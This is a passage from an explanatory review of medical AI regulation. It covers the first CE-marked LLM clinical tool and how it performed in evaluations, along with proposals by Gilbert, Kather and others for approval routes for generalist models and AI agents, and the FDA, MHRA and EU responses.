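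These results make the 2024 table's rating of LLMs' contextual reasoning as "limited to moderate" seem dated. They do not settle whether a checked source is worth having, because the study compared the system with physicians, not with a version of itself that could consult a graph. Simulated cases also leave out the untidy records that the curator is meant to organize. A system can also reach the right diagnosis without letting an assessor trace each statement to its source, which Gilbert and colleagues wanted graphs to make possible.

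### LLM products with CE marking

When the comment appeared, Gilbert predicted that systems combining LLMs with knowledge graphs were "more likely to achieve early approval in conservative regulatory pathways", according to TU Dresden's *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024). In early 2025 he told the magazine of VDE, a German technology association, that he knew of no approved LLM-based medical device.

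The first came soon afterwards. In April 2025 VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025) announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* notes that ventilators and infusion pumps typically belong to the same class. Prof. Valmed is intended to help medical professionals diagnose illness and choose treatment. Its LLM uses RAG to search a database of validated medical sources and answers with references. VDE helped develop the product and prepare its approval, so VDE has an interest in praising it, but independent researchers also describe Prof. Valmed as a certified class IIb device.

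Gilbert was therefore right that an LLM tied to a checked source could win approval early. His claim about knowledge graphs remains unconfirmed, because public descriptions of Prof. Valmed mention a curated database but no knowledge graph, and its maker has not disclosed exactly how it works. One approval also can't show that such systems are *more likely* to be approved. That would require knowing how many makers of LLMs without retrieval applied and failed.

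The certificate also gives less reason to worry that enforcing the MDR would effectively ban LLM products. It shows that a manufacturer can meet the law's requirements, at least with a tool for professionals.

Certification has not made Prof. Valmed more accurate than all its rivals. In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) gave it 130 neurology questions in June 2025 that they had earlier put to 16 other set-ups. It answered 76.2% correctly, 14.6% inaccurately and 6.9% wrongly, and refused the remaining three questions, all about diagnosing brain death. It did significantly better than eight of the other set-ups, including all those without retrieval or web search. Only Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, limited to the two neurology sites, did significantly better than Prof. Valmed. The benchmark was public before the test,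 so the model behind Prof. Valmed may have been trained on the questions.

Retrieval gave no visible advantage on rare diseases. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the three systems on 60 written cases. OpenEvidence, a free tool for health professionals that searches the medical literature, put the correct diagnosis first in 35.0% of them, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 26.7% and Prof. Valmed in 23.3%. The differences between any two systems were not statistically significant, and 60 cases are too few to detect small ones. Kremer and colleagues suggest that relevant evidence on rare diseases is scarce and hard to find, and that a model may fail to use it even when the search finds it. That would explain why a controlled source helped much less here than it did with guideline questions.

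They also found that Prof. Valmed frequently cited sources that seemed unrelated to the case, often drug information sheets. This is a more serious problem for the curator idea than a middling score. Masanneck and colleagues attribute the product's certification to its transparent, traceable links to evidence, but a link helps a doctor only if it leads to a source that supports the answer. Outsiders couldn't tell how the notified body weighed this, because the tests behind the certificate were not public when Kirschner and colleagues wrote.

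Two later products are closer to the curator of the 2024 comment, since their task is to record information. In February 2026 Tandem Health obtained class IIa certification for an LLM tool that suggests diagnosis and procedure codes from consultation notes. The clinician selects the right ones, according to *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*. The company's tool for writing the notes reached the same class later that year, and in *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* the company promises that nothing enters the record without a clinician's approval. Tandem Health's announcements do not mention retrieval or graphs, so these products support the case for a limited task and human sign-off more than for a particular technology.

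The company says it is seeking certification because the next clinician will base decisions on what the record contains. A wrong code from such software can affect treatment years later, though the software is easy to mistake for office equipment. According to Tandem Health, Sweden's medicines regulator already classifies AI documentation assistants as medical devices.

Approved products may fall behind in such a fast-moving field. Kirschner and colleagues point out that a certified system may adopt new models later than its uncertified competitors because of the rules on controlled change. Tandem Health nevertheless says it wants to keep releasing improvements daily. A checked source could help where the maker can update the facts without replacing the model, but the maker would still have to show that the change is safe.

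The US FDA cleared a diabetes app by the company UpDoc in December 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Patients talk to an LLM, which guides them through changes to their insulin under a plan set by their own doctor. According to the law firm Steptoe, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose rather than the LLM, and the FDA put the app in the same product category as drug dose calculators. This product for patients uses the same division of labour as the 2024 comment, with the LLM handling the language and a more predictable component supplying the medical content.

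## New approval routes for broader systems, and how others responded

Each LLM product with CE marking has a limited, stated purpose, such as suggesting diagnosis codes. Kather and Gilbert doubt that the rules for CE marking can work for systems that perform many tasks. They want regulators to enforce the current rules but have also argued for changing them, first for generalist medical AI and then for AI agents.

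### Generalist models in cancer care

In April 2024 Gilbert and Kather published *Guardrails for the use of generalist AI in cancer care*, a two-page comment in *Nature Reviews Cancer* on generalist medical AI, meaning one model that handles many medical tasks and kinds of data. Such a model could interpret a colorectal cancer patient's endoscopy videos, pathology slides and health records, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Cancer treatment*. It could also attempt tasks for which its developers gave it no examples.

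Device rules are designed for products with a fixed purpose, specific clinical indications and a defined group of patients. Extending any of these after approval requires another review. This is manageable for software that only detects polyps, but generalist models, like chatbots, are hard to certify because their scope is open-ended. According to EKFZ for Digital Health, every international framework excluded such models at the time. The exclusion was probably more practical than legal, since a model sold for diagnosis is still a device even if its maker cannot show that it complies.

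Gilbert and Kather saw policy-makers as facing "a stark choice" between radically adapting the rules, blocking generalist models and forcing them into narrower tasks. They thought it impossible to stop patients and doctors from using general-purpose models and unapproved decision support, which is an argument against blocking the models.

Under the present rules, a regulator could approve the model as a device and restrict the prompts that clinicians may use. The colorectal model might then be used to check whether a slide shows cancer but not to recommend chemotherapy, and its maker could test it on that smaller set of questions. Gilbert and his co-authors recommended a similar approach to chatbot developers in 2023. By 2024 Gilbert was objecting that it forces capable models "onto narrow tracks" because the rules were written before anyone anticipated such models. The two positions are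 compatible, since the first was advice on meeting the current law and the second is a view of how the law should change. How much patients would lose from these restrictions depends on how well models answer questions they weren't designed for. Microsoft's 2026 results on hard diagnostic cases make that loss look larger than it did in 2024, though the cases were simulated.

Gilbert and Kather therefore favoured flexible rules, with physicians keeping the central role as "empowered information interpreters". How well this protects patients depends on physicians' working conditions. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient cannot recheck hours of video and a stack of slides. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that a "human in the loop" can become superficial governance, with a person nominally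 responsible for a decision that the system has already shaped. Physicians also cannot provide this protection when patients consult a chatbot alone, which Gilbert and Kather consider impossible to prevent.

### Options for AI agents

In July 2025, Freyer, Jayabalan, Kather and Gilbert published *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* in *Nature Medicine*. An AI agent is a system in which an LLM plans and carries out a multi-step task using tools and databases. According to *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*, from EKFZ for Digital Health, the LLM makes the decisions, handles errors and detects when the task is complete.

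Suppose a hospital uses an agent to prepare a cancer patient's treatment plan. The agent fetches the record, runs an image-analysis tool on the latest scan, looks up the guideline and orders a missing blood test. An assessor could test each tool separately, but the agent uses a different sequence for each patient. If the agent misreads the scan, the mistake affects every later step, and clinicians might not see it until the plan is finished.

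The authors argued that meaningful use of such agents will probably remain impossible in the medium term without substantial reform. They discussed several options:

| Time frame | Option | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Enforcement discretion | The regulator accepts that the agent is a device but does not enforce certain requirements |
| Short term | Non-device category | Some systems with a medical purpose fall outside ordinary device law |
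| Medium term | Voluntary alternative pathway | The manufacturer may choose a more flexible approval route instead of the standard one |
| Medium term | Adaptive pathway | Oversight continues after release, using data from real use and repeated updates |
| Long term | Clinician-style qualification | The system goes through structured training and gains autonomy only after performing safely and effectively |

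Enforcement discretion is the quickest option because it needs no new approval route. In a 2024 briefing for its digital health advisers, the FDA explained why generative AI makes this discretion harder to apply. The agency generally does not enforce device rules on a simple app that looks up whether a herb and a drug interact. If a developer rebuilds that app with generative AI, the app might invent an interaction or direct the patient to a different treatment. Its stated purpose would be the same, but the reason for leniency would no longer apply. An agent can exceed its stated purpose in even more ways, because it can act as well as write.

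A non-device category would relieve makers of even more duties. In the EU, products outside the MDR also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for devices, so legislators would have to write replacement safeguards. Without them, the maker of a capable agent could have fewer duties than the maker of an insulin calculator.

The authors consider voluntary alternative and adaptive pathways the most effective and realistic options. They want an alternative to routes such as 510(k), the standard American one, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA expects that a generative product will often fail this comparison, even when its intended use is the same, because the technology raises different questions about safety. In their January 2025 comment, Freyer and colleagues suggested letting manufacturers choose between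 510(k) and a route tailored to innovative devices. They noted that several regulators had proposed such pathways and that pilots were under way, including one in Britain.

On an adaptive pathway, the maker of the hospital agent might need less evidence before release but would have to report how the agent performs and submit updates for review. The regulator could send a maker that broke the rules back to the standard route. That threat works only if the regulator notices the problem in time and is willing to withdraw a tool that hospitals rely on. Patients treated in the early months also bear more of the risk.

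An adaptive pathway would also demand a lot of regulators, because they would have to oversee many changing products continuously. The authors reject regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test products under a regulator's supervision, as a route to widespread use because they demand too much of the authorities. An adaptive pathway can grow larger than a sandbox only if manufacturers or hospitals do most of the monitoring, and then someone has to check that they do it honestly.

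### Qualifying AI like a clinician

David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel had proposed the long-term option in *NEJM AI* in 2024. Freyer and colleagues describe their proposal as treating LLMs as a form of intelligence instead of as devices, and training and testing them much like health professionals. This deals directly with open-ended scope, since a medical school tests students on only a sample of the cases they might meet, then lets graduates practise under supervision.

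In January 2025 Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert called the idea "highly speculative at the moment" and said it did not fit the narrow concept of current regulation. They also pointed out that much of a health application outside its LLM is ordinary medical software that the present rules can handle. Six months later, in the agents paper with Jayabalan and Kather, Freyer and Gilbert included a similar model among the long-term options. They treated the idea more favourably there, but still preferred other routes for the medium term.

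The analogy is weak because passing an exam is better evidence of a doctor's wider competence than of an LLM's. A doctor who handles ten emergencies well will probably handle an eleventh well, because human medical skills tend to develop together. ChatGPT Health's uneven results on emergencies, and the failure of exam questions to predict how Bean and colleagues' participants would fare, suggest that nobody can assume the same of LLMs. Supervised practice would therefore have to count for more than the exam. Even then, a change to the underlying model might invalidate what the supervision had established, whereas a doctor's abilities do not usually change so suddenly.

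### Is it consistent to ask for enforcement and discretion?

Kather and Gilbert ask regulators to act against unapproved chatbots but also suggest leaving some requirements unenforced. These positions are consistent if enforcement depends on risk. Freyer and colleagues made that distinction in January 2025, supporting enforcement discretion for low-risk products and the removal of clearly unsafe ones even while policy is still changing.

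Enforcement discretion also differs from the present inaction. A regulator that openly uses discretion tells developers which products it will exempt from enforcement and why, and can reverse the decision if those products cause harm. If a regulator does nothing, a careful company that seeks approval has to compete with careless ones that do not.

The January argument for discretion does not cover an agent that orders tests or changes medication, because such an agent is not low-risk. The best way to reconcile the agents paper with the call for enforcement is to read "certain requirements" narrowly, since it would be hard to justify waiving approval entirely for autonomous agents while requiring it for a symptom checker. A regulator might, for instance, relax the rules on approving every update but still require safety testing, incident reports and a responsible manufacturer.

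### Rival proposals

In *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models*, Meskó and Topol (2023) called for a new regulatory category for LLMs. They argued that LLMs differ from medical AI already on the market because they work across many fields, adapt their answers to the user and keep gaining abilities. GPT-4 was about to add image analysis when they wrote, so they wanted rules that would also cover sound and video. They also proposed regulating the companies that develop LLMs instead of every version of a model.

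Regulating companies would ease the problem of constant updates, since a trusted developer would not need a new review for each one. But a good company can still give patients a version that is worse at recognising a stroke. A drawback of a category based on technology is that two symptom checkers could face different rules only because one contains an LLM, whereas the MDR starts from what the maker intends the product to do.

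Meskó and Topol are close to existing law on which LLMs need regulating. They wrote that a regulator needs rules for LLMs only if developers claim a medical purpose for a model or adapt it towards one. Their category would therefore exclude ordinary ChatGPT, as the MDR does.

Freyer and colleagues describe a "progress-first" side that objects to device regulation more broadly, considering the rules too slow for digital products, too expensive and a handicap against competitors in less regulated countries. Critics on the other side think LLMs are too unpredictable for any role in medical decisions today. Gilbert and Kather partly agree with the progress-first side, warning that rigid rules could hold back AI in healthcare, but they want a workable approval process rather than simply fewer checks.

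Recent American reporting suggests that regulatory uncertainty is also holding companies back. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many developers are keeping to products that don't trigger device rules until the FDA clarifies what it needs, because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." The head of the imaging company Aidoc called specific guidance helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, who runs UpDoc, the maker of the insulin app, warned that without FDA leadership companies would face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors and reactionary responses, which is close to Kather and Gilbert's prediction. All three have a stake in the rules, and none measured how much regulation slows development.

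### Reception and the ESMO guidance

Much of the press coverage of the two papers came from the university's own publicity. TU Dresden (2025) quoted Gilbert calling for "bold and forward-thinking reforms" and urging regulators to start preparing. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents* repeated the phrase and closely followed the university's summary of the options without evaluating the proposals.

Neither paper appears to have drawn a direct reply in a journal, and no later review is known to have examined the proposed pathways in detail. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert cited the cancer comment in January 2025, but Gilbert also co-wrote that comment.

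No official document is known to cite either paper. The nearest candidate is the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency mentions two recent studies proposing regulation modelled on medical training, licensing exams and supervised practice, but does not name them. The description fits Blumenthal and Patel better than it fits the agents paper, which favours other routes.

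Kather and Gilbert have been more visibly involved in professional guidance. In 2025 the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published recommendations on using LLMs in cancer care, known as ELCAP. Kather led the 20-member international panel, and Gilbert and Wiest were co-authors, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Safe use of LLMs in oncology*. Because Kather and Gilbert helped write the guidance, ESMO's adoption of their ideas is not an independent endorsement.

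ELCAP contains 23 consensus statements and sorts LLMs by user. Chatbots for patients should complement clinical care and have clear ways to pass problems to a clinician. Tools for professionals need formal validation, and a human must remain accountable for clinical decisions. Systems that work in the background of hospital records need testing before use, continuous monitoring, and revalidation when data sources or processes change.

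ELCAP resembles Kather and Gilbert's regulatory proposals, particularly in keeping clinicians responsible and monitoring systems after release. But it covers only assistive LLMs under human oversight. Kather said that autonomous agents raise distinct problems and will need their own guidance, so the society has not endorsed a new approval route for them.

### What the FDA is considering

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 is closer to the proposals than ELCAP is. It outlines two measures of risk. The first is how much the software does: it may give information, direct a user's action, act under a professional's supervision, or act fully on its own. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An agent that drafts a letter would therefore have a very different risk level from one that adjusts insulin, even if both used the same LLM.

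The FDA is also considering a "competency" assessment, loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it would begin with benchmarks of clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. "Clinical confirmation" would follow and might involve running the product silently alongside normal care, having it talk to actors playing patients, or conducting a prospective study. The assessment would cover the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model.

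Lenz, a medical device specialist, argues that this is essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. If so, the FDA is using the terms of medical training without adopting Blumenthal and Patel's more radical idea of treating AI as something other than a device. Lenz also notes that the agency does not explain how makers should set the design requirements that would determine the pass marks. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

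The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, which is the central trade-off in an adaptive pathway. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested such trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

A pilot called TEMPO already exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. TEMPO therefore combines discretion with monitoring, but therapy is hardly the low-risk use for which Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert recommended discretion.

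Several matters that concern Kather and Gilbert remain open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not say which generative products are devices or which would receive enforcement discretion. The agency also proposes no separate framework for agents. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy change and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers, so formal rules could be years away.

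The health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. The department apparently doesn't count UpDoc's app as enabled by generative AI, probably because a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose.

### Reform in Britain and the EU

Britain is closer to adopting a staged route. The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the commission reported a year later after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. In its call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The 761 respondents were self-selected people and organisations, so the figure does not measure public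 opinion.

The commission recommended staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. New models would work under close supervision and tight limits until their performance in real use justified fuller authorisation. The commission also recommended monitoring throughout a product's life and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. Kather and Gilbert recommend a similar combination of flexible entry and firm enforcement, though nothing shows that the commission took it from them.

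*Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (MHRA, 2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. This does not yet create a new approval route. *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports that the government has committed to exploring staged authorisation, and that the MHRA will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. The MHRA also promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and is using its AI Airlock programme to test how developers and hospitals can monitor products after release.

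In the EU, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR is still pending, so makers of generalist models and agents have only the existing routes. A voluntary alternative pathway would probably require legislation, because the MDR itself sets out how manufacturers must demonstrate compliance. Enforcement discretion is also harder to organise than in the United States, because national authorities police the market and one country's decision not to enforce the rules would not bind the others. When ESMO released its guidance, Gilbert complained that implementation varies even within the EU and called for pragmatic EU-wide standards.
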